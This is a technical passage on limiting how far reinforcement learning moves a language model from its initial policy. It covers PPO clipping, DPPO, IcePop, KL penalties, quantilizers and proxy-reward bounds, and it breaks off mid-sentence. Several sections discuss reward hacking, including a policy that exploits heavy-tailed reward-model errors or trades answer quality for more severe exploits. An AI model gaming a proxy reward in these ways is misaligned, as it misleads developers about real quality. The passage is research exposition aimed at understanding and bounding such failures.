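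$$M_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } D_t > \delta \text{ and } A_t(r_t - 1) > 0 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $D_t$ is the estimated divergence and $\delta$ is a threshold. The method multiplies the token's term in the surrogate by $M_t$. As in PPO, a token loses its gradient only if its probability has already moved in the direction that its advantage favours.

Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so DPPO normally treats all tokens other than the sampled one as a single category. The total variation distance is then the size of the change in the sampled token's probability. In the example, it is 0.19 for the common token and 0.002 for the rare one. A threshold of 0.15 stops the common token from falling further but lets the rare token keep rising, which is the reverse of what PPO does. Most of the large DPPO runs used a looser threshold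 of 0.2, which the common token's fall from 0.99 to 0.80 would not have reached.

This shortcut can underestimate the true distance but never overestimate it. For the three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, it would give zero because the sampled token's probability never changed. A more detailed version tracks the 20 most likely tokens separately. In one run, these tokens accounted for 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps. Both versions of DPPO performed about equally well.

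The larger experiments used about 13,000 maths problems and Qwen models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. In all five set-ups, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and ended with better results on problems from a US mathematics competition. Training collapsed in one set-up with GRPO, and in another with a method that keeps every token's gradient however far the token's probability has moved. DPPO still only removes an incentive. Its mask has no term that pulls the policy back, so shared parameters and momentum can carry the policy past the threshold, just as they can carry a ratio past 1.2.

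### One gradient step per batch

Clipping has no effect until a ratio has moved away from 1. If developers take a single gradient step on each fresh batch, all the ratios equal 1 when the optimizer computes the gradient, and they start at 1 again for the next batch. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that clipping is inactive in this case and each token's gradient is the ordinary policy gradient, which is its advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. Narrowing the clipping range from 0.2 to 0.01 would change nothing. Engstrom and colleagues observe the same of the first of several steps, and add that this step can move the policy arbitrarily far.

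Clipping can therefore take effect when training reuses a batch or splits it into smaller groups. Qi and colleagues' runs of a 30-billion-parameter model without adapters (small add-on weights that developers can train instead of the full model) split each batch of 256 prompts into groups of 32, which gave eight gradient steps per pass. Only the first of these steps started from the policy that produced the batch.

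When an update takes only one gradient step, the learning rate and gradient clipping limit how far the policy moves. Gradient clipping, which is unrelated to PPO's clipping, scales down the gradient when its norm across all parameters exceeds a cap. The cap was 0.5 in the PPO implementation that Engstrom and colleagues studied.

Both settings act on the parameters and only indirectly on the probabilities. As in the earlier two-action example, the same parameter change can shift one probability a lot and another hardly at all. A low learning rate usually keeps changes in behaviour small, but it does not limit them to a set number of nats.

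### Stale samples and mismatched engines

The calculation so far assumes that the probabilities in the ratio's denominator are the ones that produced the sample. Since 2025, researchers have paid much more attention to cases where they are not. Developers usually generate answers with one program, the inference engine, and compute gradients with another, the training engine. Even with identical weights, the two engines give a token slightly different probabilities because they differ in numerical precision and implementation. The samples may also be stale, because the weights have changed since the inference engine produced them.

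Suppose the inference engine sampled a token with a probability of 0.10. The training engine gives the same token 0.11 with the same weights. By the time training on the batch begins, the weights have changed and the probability is 0.14, and a few gradient steps later it is 0.16. Whether PPO clips this token, if its advantage is positive, depends on which earlier probability goes into the ratio:

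| Probability in the denominator | Ratio | Above 1.2? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, recorded by the inference engine | 1.60 | Yes |
| 0.11, recomputed by the training engine with the old weights | 1.45 | Yes |
| 0.14, recomputed when training on the batch begins | 1.14 | No |

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* explains that, with the last choice, clipping limits only the change within the batch, not the staleness or the difference between the engines.

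Qi and colleagues tested how much the denominator matters. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. They took four gradient steps on each batch, which held eight answers to each of 64 problems. Runs with no step limit collapsed as the gap between the training and inference engines widened, even at a very low learning rate. So did runs that used PPO-style clipping against probabilities recomputed by the training engine. Runs with DPPO came close to full accuracy when divergence was measured from the inference engine's probabilities, but collapsed when it was measured from the recomputed probabilities.

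They then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse. It was enough to block updates from tokens with a negative advantage whose probability had dropped by at least 0.5 since sampling, which made up no more than 0.5% of updates. Blocking only drops of at least 0.8 did not prevent the collapse. So the damage in this test came from much larger drops than the one from 0.99 to 0.80 that the paper uses to criticize PPO. They also chose a low-precision number format to expose numerical problems, so training may be more stable when the engines match better.

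Another approach keeps PPO's clipping and adds a separate check on the engines. A rule called IcePop divides the training engine's probability for each token by the inference engine's and discards the token if the result $k_t$ falls outside a set interval. *InftyThink+* (2026) writes the combined objective for a token as

$$M(k_t)\,\min\big(r_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_t\big), \qquad M(k_t) = \begin{cases} k_t & \text{if } \alpha \le k_t \le \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

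Inside the interval, the factor $k_t$ corrects for the inference engine sampling the token more or less often than the training engine would have. A token outside the interval does not affect the update.

*Every Step Evolves* (2025), the report on the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, tested IcePop with an interval of 0.5 to 5. Under plain GRPO, Ring-1T's gradients and the gap between its training and inference engines both grew rapidly, and IcePop largely stopped this growth. On a smaller model, IcePop also beat truncated importance sampling, which caps the correction factor instead of discarding the token. Qi and colleagues likewise found that truncation made training less stable, probably because it mostly weakens the signal from rare tokens.

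Other developers have adopted the rule. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a language model trained with IcePop and an interval from $1/\beta$ to $\beta$, which treats a doubling and a halving of the probability alike. Its developers trained it entirely on-policy, meaning on samples from the current version of the model, where PPO's own clipping has little or no effect. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026) describes a model that reads text in images, whose training skips an update if no token in the group passes.

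IcePop also uses a ratio, so it allows smaller differences in probability for unlikely tokens than for likely ones. If the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training engine gives it 0.006, $k_t$ is 6, and an interval of 0.5 to 5 excludes the token. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.80, $k_t$ is 0.81 and the token stays in.

PPO's clipping, DPPO and IcePop all compare the policy with a recent version of itself, or with the same version running on another engine, and none of them uses the initial policy. If the two engines computed identical probabilities, IcePop would discard nothing, however far the model had drifted from the initial policy.

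This matters when the reward comes from a reward model, as an experiment by Qi and colleagues shows. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPPO and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judging model compares the tested model's answers with another model's. After 150 steps, its length-adjusted win rate had risen from 59% to 81%, ahead of GRPO's 77%. Between steps 150 and 450, the score from the reward model rose from 51 to 70, but the later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval, even though DPPO limited every update. The researchers attributed the decline to reward hacking, though the judging model is also only a proxy for what people want.

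## Penalizing total distance from the initial policy

Unlike a step limit, a total-distance penalty brings the initial policy into the objective. If $\pi_0$ is the initial policy and $R$ the proxy reward, training maximizes

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \parallel \pi_0(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

The coefficient $\beta$ works as a price. At $\beta = 0.1$, each nat of divergence costs as much as losing 0.1 of reward.

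### Where the penalty came from

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used this objective in *Sequence Tutor* to train networks that composed melodies or wrote out the structures of drug-like molecules. They trained a network on existing examples, froze a copy of it, and then trained a second network with reinforcement learning to follow rules such as those of music theory. Their objective was the reward divided by a constant $c$, minus the KL divergence from the frozen copy, which is the formula above with $\beta = c$ and everything divided by $c$. They wanted a method that didn't treat either the data or the reward as a perfect measure of success, since hand-written rewards "often … cannot be fully trusted".

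They also explained how their method differed from Ψ-learning, an earlier method with nearly the same mathematics. Ψ-learning penalizes divergence from the previous iteration's policy, so it limits each update and still solves the original reward problem. Their method penalizes divergence from a frozen copy of the initial policy, and this penalty changes which policy is best.

Ziegler and colleagues brought the penalty to large language models. They subtracted it from the reward of each answer:

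$$R(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

On average, the second term is $\beta$ times the KL divergence. They also rescaled the reward model to give its scores for the initial policy's answers mean 0 and variance 1, so one unit of reward equals one standard deviation of those scores.

On two of their tasks, annotators judged whether a story continuation was cheerful, in one task, or vividly descriptive, in the other. The researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, as well as to guard against a faulty reward model.

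Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust $\beta$ after each update:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{D_t - D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

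where $D_t$ is the current KL divergence from the initial policy. Their targets were 10 nats for cheerful continuations and 6 for descriptive ones, each 24 tokens long. If the target is 10 and the policy is at 11, $\beta$ rises by 1%. The clipping limits any change to 2%, so $\beta$ needs about 35 updates to double. These runs had about 1,950 updates in total.

For summarization, they fixed $\beta$ at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Lambert describes a general return to small fixed coefficients, such as 0.05 in the training code open-instruct, though many recipes for reasoning models have no penalty. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that human ratings were best with coefficients of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

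### Clipping and the penalty in the same loop

A typical PPO run applies the penalty to the rewards and uses clipping to limit the updates. The training program computes the log-probability of each token in a batch under the previous policy and the frozen initial policy, then reduces the token's reward by $\beta$ times the difference. It computes advantages from the adjusted rewards, and the optimizer takes gradient steps on the clipped objective.

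The two limits respond to different changes. In this example, both tokens have positive advantages, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the clipping range is 0.2:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the initial policy | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Probability under the previous policy | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Probability after some gradient steps | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Ratio that PPO clips | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| Does clipping remove the gradient? | No | Yes |
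| Penalty subtracted from the token's reward | 0.11 | 0 |

Token A has become three times as likely since training began, but only 10% more likely in this update. Token B's probability has changed a lot in this update and had not changed before it. The penalty for token B's change appears only in the next batch.

Because the penalty is part of the reward here, it affects the policy only through the advantage. If a token's advantage is still positive after the penalty and its ratio has passed 1.2, clipping removes the token's whole gradient, including the part that comes from the penalty.

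GRPO usually keeps the two terms separate. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, write its objective as the clipped term minus $\beta$ times an estimate of the per-token KL,

$$k_3 = \frac{\pi_0}{\pi} - \ln\frac{\pi_0}{\pi} - 1$$

evaluated at the sampled token. This quantity is never negative, and its average over tokens from the current policy is exactly the KL divergence. The penalty keeps its gradient even when clipping removes the reward's.

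However, the samples come from the previous policy, so a correct estimate must multiply $k_3$ by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the previous policy's. Zhang and colleagues point out that GRPO omits this ratio, so its gradient generally differs from that of the intended penalty.

The difference already appears at the first gradient step. The intended penalty weights the gradient of a token's log-probability by $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$, whereas differentiating $k_3$ gives a weight of $1 - \pi_0/\pi$. For a token that has risen from 0.01 to 0.5, the weights are 3.9 and 0.98. For one that has risen from 0.0001 to 0.5, they are 8.5 and 0.9998. GRPO's version therefore pulls both tokens back almost equally, although the second was a hundred times less likely under the initial policy. On average, its first step follows the gradient of the reversed KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\,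 \pi)$, which penalizes dropping old answers more than adopting new ones.

### The best policy is a reweighted copy of the initial one

If the optimizer could reach any policy, the penalized objective would have a simple solution. Take a single prompt and define

$$\pi^{*}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

This is an exponential tilt of the initial policy. It multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of its scaled reward, and dividing by $Z$ makes the results sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

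$$R(y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^{*}(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \ln Z$$

Substituting this for $R$ in the objective, the terms in $\ln \pi_0$ cancel:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi^{*})$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, so, as Lambert notes, maximizing the penalized reward means minimizing the KL divergence from the tilt $\pi^{*}$ in the second term. That divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^{*}$, so the tilt is the unique best policy.

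Suppose that in the example with a short and a long answer, each with an initial probability of 0.5, the long answer has a reward of 1 and the short one 0. The tilt then gives the long answer a probability of 0.73 at $\beta = 1$, 0.9 at $\beta = 0.455$ (the policy used as an example before), and 0.99995 at $\beta = 0.1$.

Two answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the initial policy, and an answer that the initial policy never gives stays at zero probability. Similarly, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) argue in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* that tilting a frozen policy can preserve or reweight the kinds of behaviour it already has, but cannot add new ones. This restriction protects less than it seems to, because a language model gives almost every string of text some probability. At $\beta = 0.1$, one extra unit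 of reward multiplies an answer's probability relative to the others by about 22,000.

In practice, training only approaches the tilt. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the tilt's reward for a small model by sampling many continuations from the initial policy and reweighting them. After training on 2 million continuations, their policies received noticeably less reward than the tilt at the same KL divergence, though more training closed most of the gap.

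### How far the optimum can move

The initial policy pays no penalty, so its penalized reward is its ordinary expected reward. The optimum must do at least as well. If $\Delta R$ is the gain in expected proxy reward from $\pi_0$ to $\pi^{*}$, then $\Delta R - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{*} \parallel \pi_0) \ge 0$, and therefore

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{*} \parallel \pi_0) \le \frac{\Delta R}{\beta}$$

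With $\beta = 0.1$, a gain of 1 allows at most 10 nats. With $\beta = 0.02$ it allows 50.

Putting $\pi_0$ into the formula for $J_\beta$ shows how much room the inequality leaves:

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\beta} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{*} \parallel \pi_0) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \parallel \pi^{*})$$

At $\beta = 0.455$, the gain in the two-answer example is 0.4, and 0.4/0.455 is 0.879. The two KL divergences, 0.368 and 0.511 nats, also add up to 0.879. When the policy moves only a little, the two divergences are nearly equal, so the actual divergence is about half the limit.

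The inequality allows any divergence if the reward rises enough, so the designer does not set a fixed cap. If the reward always lies between 0 and 1, the gain cannot exceed 1 and the optimum stays within $1/\beta$ nats of the initial policy. A reward model's scores are usually unbounded. On Ziegler and colleagues' scale, a gain of three standard deviations at $\beta = 0.03$ would allow 100 nats. The inequality also holds for each prompt separately, so the penalty allows the most movement on the prompts where the proxy reward can rise furthest, whether or not the true reward rises too.

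Even this limit may fail during training, because it is guaranteed only for policies whose penalized reward is at least the initial policy's, and a noisy or oversized update can push a policy below that level. Ziegler and colleagues' controller adjusts the penalty coefficient to keep the divergence near a fixed target, but it does so only after the policy has moved, and it changes the coefficient by at most 2% per update.

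### What a bounded divergence implies about reward errors

Suppose that training ends within a known KL divergence $D$ of the initial policy. Let $V$ be the true reward and $X = R - V$ the proxy's error. People who have checked the proxy on the initial policy's answers may know the average error there, but they also need to know how much larger it can be for the new policy.

If $X$ always lies between $-B$ and $B$, the average can change by at most $2B$ times the total variation distance between the policies. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to $\sqrt{D/2}$, so

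$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[X] \le B\sqrt{2D}$$

If the reward and the true reward both lie between 0 and 1, $B$ is 1, and a policy 0.02 nats from the initial policy can have an average error at most 0.2 higher. At 2 nats the bound reaches $2B$, the largest change possible between any two policies, so it gives no information beyond that distance. Both of Ziegler and colleagues' targets were well above 2 nats.

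A tighter inequality would not make the guarantee useful. Suppose a policy picks only from answers that hold a fraction $q$ of the initial policy's probability, and keeps their relative probabilities. Its KL divergence from the initial policy is $\ln(1/q)$, so a limit of 2 nats lets it restrict itself to any 14% of the original probability. If the error is $B$ on those answers and $-B$ on the rest, this restriction raises the average error by $1.73B$.

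The bound improves if large errors are rare. An error is sub-Gaussian with scale $\sigma$ under the initial policy if, for every number $\lambda$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[e^{\lambda(X - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[X])}\Big] \le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Roughly, large errors must be at least as rare as they would be in a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The calculation for the exponential tilt gives the bound. No policy can have a penalized reward above $\beta \ln Z$, and this is true for any function in place of the reward. Using the error minus its initial average as that function gives

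$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[X] \le \beta D + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

for every positive $\beta$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\beta = \sigma/\sqrt{2D}$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$. An error between $-B$ and $B$ is always sub-Gaussian with scale $B$, so the earlier bound is a special case.

| KL divergence | Maximum growth in average error | Smallest share of the initial answers a policy can select |
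|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | $1.0\,\sigma$ | 61% |
| 2 nats | $2.0\,\sigma$ | 14% |
| 6 nats | $3.5\,\sigma$ | 1 in 403 |
| 10 nats | $4.5\,\sigma$ | 1 in 22,000 |

A policy reaches this maximum when the error is normally distributed and training exploits only the error. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise of the same variance, as in the earlier example, the error grows by $\sigma\sqrt{D}$ instead.

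It is hard to estimate $\sigma$, which may be far larger than the standard deviation in a sample. Suppose that one answer in a thousand has an error of 1 and the rest have none, so the standard deviation is 0.03. A policy can move entirely onto the faulty answers while staying within 6.9 nats of the initial policy. This raises the average error by 0.999, so $\sigma$ must be at least 0.27. If annotators checked 600 of the initial policy's answers, there is a 55% chance that they would find no faulty ones. A check on the initial policy can therefore be used to bound the trained policy's error only if somebody also knows how the errors behave in answers too rare to have appeared in the check.

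### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a limit whose guarantee doesn't require knowing the error's distribution. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the problem using an agent that has to make money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash. Her quantilizer ranks the actions of a trusted base policy by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction $q$, and samples from these in proportion to their original probabilities.

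No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $c(y) \ge 0$ is a cost that the proxy leaves out, its expected value can grow by at most the same factor:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,c(y) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,c(y) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]$$

Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best choice under this cap. The essay *when to use quantilization* explains that no other policy earns a higher proxy reward without making some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was originally. Quantilizing raises the probabilities of the best-scoring actions as far as the cap allows and drops the rest. Taking the best of $N$ samples from the base policy has a similar effect, and makes no answer more than $N$ times as likely.

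A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction $q$ of answers has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/q)$ from the initial policy, or 4.6 nats for the top 1%. It also makes no answer more than $1/q$ times as likely, but another policy within 4.6 nats can exceed that cap by a huge factor. Suppose one answer in a million causes a disaster with a harm of a million, and the others cause none. The initial policy's expected harm is 1, and a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% has an expected harm of at most 100. A policy limited only to 4.6 nats can give the disastrous answer 38% of the time, for an expected harm of 380,000. This is possible because the KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the increase in probability, so making an answer 380,000 times as likely adds only 12.8 nats, weighted by how often the policy gives it.

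If the reward has a maximum $R_{\max}$, an exact exponential tilt can increase an answer's probability by a factor of at most $e^{(R_{\max} - \bar R)/\beta}$, where $\bar R$ is the initial policy's average reward. With a maximum of 1, an average of 0.5 and $\beta = 0.1$, this limit is about 148. With $\beta = 0.02$, it is about 72 billion.

The guarantee depends on the cost never being negative. If harms and benefits that the proxy ignores cancel out on average under the base policy, a new policy can keep the harms and drop the benefits, so the base policy's average cost of zero does not limit the new policy's cost. The post *explained simply quantilizers* recommends the method when a designer can name a safe policy but knows little else about the cost. Selecting from a safe policy may still produce an unsafe one. If the top 1% of answers are all harmful, the quantilizer always gives a harmful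 answer. This is within the bound because 1% of the base policy's answers were already harmful.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Designers usually choose a proxy because it seems to follow what they want. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation $\rho$ over the initial policy's behaviour. One of their examples is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars. When the cars drive as people do, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. Cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the slip roads onto the motorway, so that traffic already on it moved freely while everyone else waited. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a slip road, so the correlation could hold for human driving and still fail for the trained cars.

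Their theorem gives a lower bound on the change in true reward. Let $\Delta R$ and $\Delta V$ be the changes in average proxy and true reward from the initial policy, and let $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_V$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the initial policy. Then

$$\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma_V} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)} - 1$$

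When the reward model's training answers come from the initial policy, the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ equals $C^2 - 1$, where $C$ is Tang and colleagues' coverage coefficient.

The proof rescales both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy is then $\rho$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times a remainder, which also has mean 0 and variance 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise the average remainder by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Any gain in the proxy beyond the remainder's contribution must come from the true reward.

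Suppose the correlation is 0.9, the proxy scores follow a normal distribution, and the new policy samples only from the top 10% of answers by proxy score. The average proxy score rises by 1.76 standard deviations, $\chi^2$ is 9, and the KL divergence is 2.3 nats. By the theorem, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If the policy samples only from the top 1%, the proxy score rises by 2.67 standard deviations, but $\chi^2$ is 99 and the KL divergence is 4.6 nats. Under the theorem, the true reward could then fall by as much as 1.9 standard deviations. Even with this strong correlation, the theorem guarantees improvement only when the policy moves modestly from its starting point.

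A limit on KL cannot replace the limit on $\chi^2$ in this theorem. The policy that gave the one-in-a-million answer 38% of the time had a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats from the initial policy, but its $\chi^2$ divergence was about 144,000. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalizing $\chi^2$, but the advantage was small in their own test on language models. With the best coefficients, true reward rose from 16.37 to 16.94 with a $\chi^2$ penalty and to 16.81 with a KL penalty, and the standard deviation across the KL runs was 0.27.

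Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem compares the situations two policies encounter and the actions they take. For a single answer to a prompt, this is the same as comparing the distributions over answers. Over longer tasks, an average of the differences at each decision can miss changes in the situations the policy encounters. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that tended to give slightly less insulin than the initial one stayed close to it at each decision, yet took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. They expect the distinction to matter for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

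Applying the theorem also requires estimating $\rho$, which means measuring the true reward on some of the initial policy's answers. If the lower bound is positive, the true reward has certainly risen, but the theorem does not guarantee that any policy will achieve a positive bound.

### When errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how a KL limit can fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$. Extremely large values are rare in such a distribution, but not rare enough for KL divergence to penalize them heavily.

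Suppose the proxy's error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for any $t$ above 1. The average error is 1.5. Under the initial policy, an error above 1,000 occurs once in a billion answers. A policy that produces such errors 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before has an average error of about 16.5, at a KL divergence of

$$0.01 \times \ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} + 0.99 \times \ln 0.99 \approx 0.15 \text{ nats}$$

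A policy that produces errors above a million in only one of every 100,000 answers reaches the same average, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the error were sub-Gaussian, the earlier divergence and this one would allow increases of at most $0.55\,\sigma$ and $0.02\,\sigma$, respectively. Making the errors larger and rarer can raise the average error without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. No value of $\beta$ prevents this, because $Z$ is infinite and the penalized reward has no maximum.

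Kwa and colleagues prove this for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, and for language models whose reward depends only on the finished text. If the true reward has light tails, a policy very close to the initial one cannot have a much higher or lower true reward. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true reward barely changes.

Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem still applies in the example because it requires only finite variance. The two policies have $\chi^2$ divergences of about 100,000 and 100 million, so a limit on $\chi^2$ would exclude them.

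The result is less alarming in practice for several reasons, most of which Kwa and colleagues raise. The reward models they tested did not appear to have heavy tails. They used a reward model called Starling to score 16,000 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. Scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to interpret, though consistent with light tails. They also searched for text with an extreme score. The best string they found was so improbable that giving it 1% of the time would move the policy 13.35 nats from the initial policy, yet the average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of all possible strings, so it cannot rule out worse ones.

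Training may not find a bad policy even if one exists. Kwa and colleagues describe the policies in their proof as one family of high-scoring policies among others, and think that ordinary training with a fixed $\beta$ is more likely to increase both reward and divergence. An optimizer also has to sample an answer before it can reinforce it. In 2 million samples from the initial policy, an answer with a probability of one in a billion has about a 0.2% chance of appearing. This rarity gives less protection when training can reach the answer through intermediate answers with rising scores.

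Bounding the reward removes heavy tails. A rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one has an error of at most 1 if the true reward has the same range, though the bound for such errors is uninformative once the policy is more than 2 nats from the initial policy. Kwa and colleagues warn that capping a reward may introduce a new error. For instance, an agent that trades shares could receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

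Kwa and colleagues are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller does. They imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the proxy, and how severely. Once the divergence reaches its target, the policy can gain proxy reward by making the exploits more severe and lowering the quality of its answers to offset the extra divergence. They expect the true reward to end up near its initial level, but they argue this only informally, for heavy-tailed errors.

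Light tails alone do not make the penalty safe either. Kwa and colleagues state that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, lowering $\beta$ raises the true reward without limit. Their printed proof is circular, but a direct argument works wherever the tilt exists. $e^{R/\beta}$ is the product of one factor for the true reward and one for the error, and because the two are independent, the tilt acts on the true reward as if the error were absent.

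Without independence the result fails, even if the proxy is correct on average at every level of true reward. In one of the paper's examples, the true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy is exact except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it has normal noise with variance 4. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large positive noise. The paper gives the limit of the true reward as 0, but the correct limit is 1, because noisy answers with a true reward near 1 are the most likely to get very high scores. With either limit, the true reward stops rising no matter how hard the policy optimizes the proxy.

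Kwa and colleagues think some dependence between the reward model's error and the true reward explains why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall, even though reward models seem to have light tails. Answers that a reward model overrates may have features that people dislike, in which case selecting for the error also selects against quality. A KL penalty slows that selection but does not change its direction, since the exponential tilt depends only on the proxy score.

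## How small updates add up

A step limit can also take the form of a KL penalty, with the previous policy as the reference. Write $\pi_k$ for the policy after $k$ updates, and suppose that the next update chooses the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_k)$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of each nat of movement in that update. This is the objective with the total-distance penalty, except that $\pi_k$ has replaced $\pi_0$. The solution is therefore an exponential tilt again, this time of the previous policy.

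### The composition rule

One update multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{R(y)/\lambda}$ and renormalizes. The next update starts from the result and multiplies by the same factor again. After $k$ updates,

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{kR(y)/\lambda} = \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/(\lambda/k)}$$

where $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The right-hand side is the optimum of a single problem with a penalty of $\lambda/k$ on the KL divergence from the initial policy. In other words, $k$ updates with a step penalty of $\lambda$ end exactly where one total-distance penalty would put the policy if it were $k$ times weaker.

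In the earlier example, the short and the long answer start with equal probabilities and have rewards of 0 and 1, respectively. With $\lambda = 10$, the first update raises the probability of the long answer from 0.5 to 0.525, a divergence of 0.00125 nats. After 22 updates, the probability is 0.9. A penalty on total distance from the initial policy gives the same result with a coefficient of 10/22, or about 0.455.

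*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) states the rule as a theorem and calls the identity behind it standard. Ackermann and colleagues derive the rule for reference resets, in which developers replace the reference policy with the current policy every few hundred gradient steps. Their printed formula counts one update too many because they number the initial policy 1 instead of 0.

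A coefficient of 10 would be very strict as a total-distance penalty, but as a step penalty it is equivalent to a total-distance penalty of 0.1 after 100 updates and 0.01 after 1,000, which is within the range developers use. As the number of updates grows, the equivalent penalty approaches zero and the policy concentrates on the answers with the highest proxy reward. This is why Ψ-learning still solves the original reward problem despite its penalty on each iteration.

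The rule also holds for models that act over several rounds. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that writes code, reads the output and continues. The objective subtracts a KL penalty at every round. The best policy reweights each action exponentially by its expected future reward minus future penalties, and this quantity changes whenever the reference changes. Adding the exponents over successive updates cancels these changes, so the final policy is again the optimum for $\lambda/k$, even if the tools return random results.

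### What the rule assumes

The derivation assumes a fixed reward. Subtracting the average reward for each prompt, as GRPO does, doesn't change the result, because renormalizing the probabilities cancels the constant. If the reward changes between updates, the exponents still add, and the final policy is the initial policy tilted by the sum of the rewards.

Each update must also reach its exact optimum. A few gradient steps on one batch do not achieve this, and a neural network may be unable to represent the optimum at all. If every update covers only half of the exponent, the policy needs twice as many updates to reach the same place. Irregular errors are harder to follow, but Shu and colleagues prove a bound that includes them. Let $\pi^{\dagger}$ be any policy to compare with, and let $W$ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. Over $K$ updates, the average shortfall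 in proxy reward satisfies

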